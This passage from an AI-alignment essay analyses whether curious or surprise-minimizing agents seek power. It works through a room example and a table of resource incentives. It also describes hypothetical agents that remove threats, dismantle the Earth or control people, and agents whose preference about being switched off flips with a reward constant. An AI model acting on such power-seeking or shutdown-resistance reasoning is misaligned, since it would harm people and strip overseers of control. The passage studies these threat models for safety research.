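Trained agents are seldom optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with the weaker condition that changing the training target can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. This condition fits neural networks better, but the conclusion is still about most targets, so it may not hold for a particular intrinsic reward.

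### Options and resources under each drive

The intuition behind the theorems applies better to curious agents than the theorems themselves do. Power is valuable to an agent that doesn't yet know what it will want, and an agent that seeks information can't know in advance where it will learn the most. Suppose each room holds an unknown amount of information, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8 bits. On average, an agent gets 4 bits from a single room, 6 from the best of three, and 12 if it can visit all three. The reward from each room runs out as the agent learns what is there, so it can gain from every room in turn.

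A surprise minimizer mostly acts to keep its observations similar to those it has already had. Extra options are useful to it as protection against disturbances, for example when a spare battery keeps the lights on. The incentive to protect itself can be strong even after the agent has made its surroundings calm. In the room example, the agent loses only 0.11 bits per step after a hundred steps of the stopped screen. If a disturbance that caused a loss of 820 bits had a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring at each step, the expected loss from it would be 0.82 bits per step, more than seven times as much. The agent would then gain far more from removing the threat than from making the room quieter.

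The table extends this reasoning to other rewards. It describes incentives for an ideal planner and not the results of any experiment.

| Reward | What more resources provide | When the incentive ends |
|---|---|---|
| Low surprise within an episode | Protection from disturbances | When no threat remains |
| Prediction error | More noise, and larger sensors to observe it | Never |
| Information gain about the model | New experiments | When there is nothing left to learn |
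| Information gain about the hidden state | More changing things to observe | Never |

An incentive that ends may still last long enough to do great damage. Alexander imagines the curious AI taking the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. If its reward were information gain about the model, it would lose interest in the accelerator after the last experiment, but it would have no reason to restore the Earth. A surprise minimizer would have less use for an accelerator, though it might seek control over anyone who could build one nearby.

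If being off gives a reward of zero, an agent whose reward is never negative, such as one rewarded for prediction error or expected information gain, never does better by being switched off. A surprise minimizer that models on/off features never receives a positive reward, so it never does worse by being switched off. But adding a constant to every step's reward can reverse either preference. Martin and colleagues proved this for ideal agents, and Chen may have done it unintentionally in BossFight. Whether a more capable system resisted shutdown could therefore depend on that constant, which is unrelated to whether the system seeks or avoids surprise.
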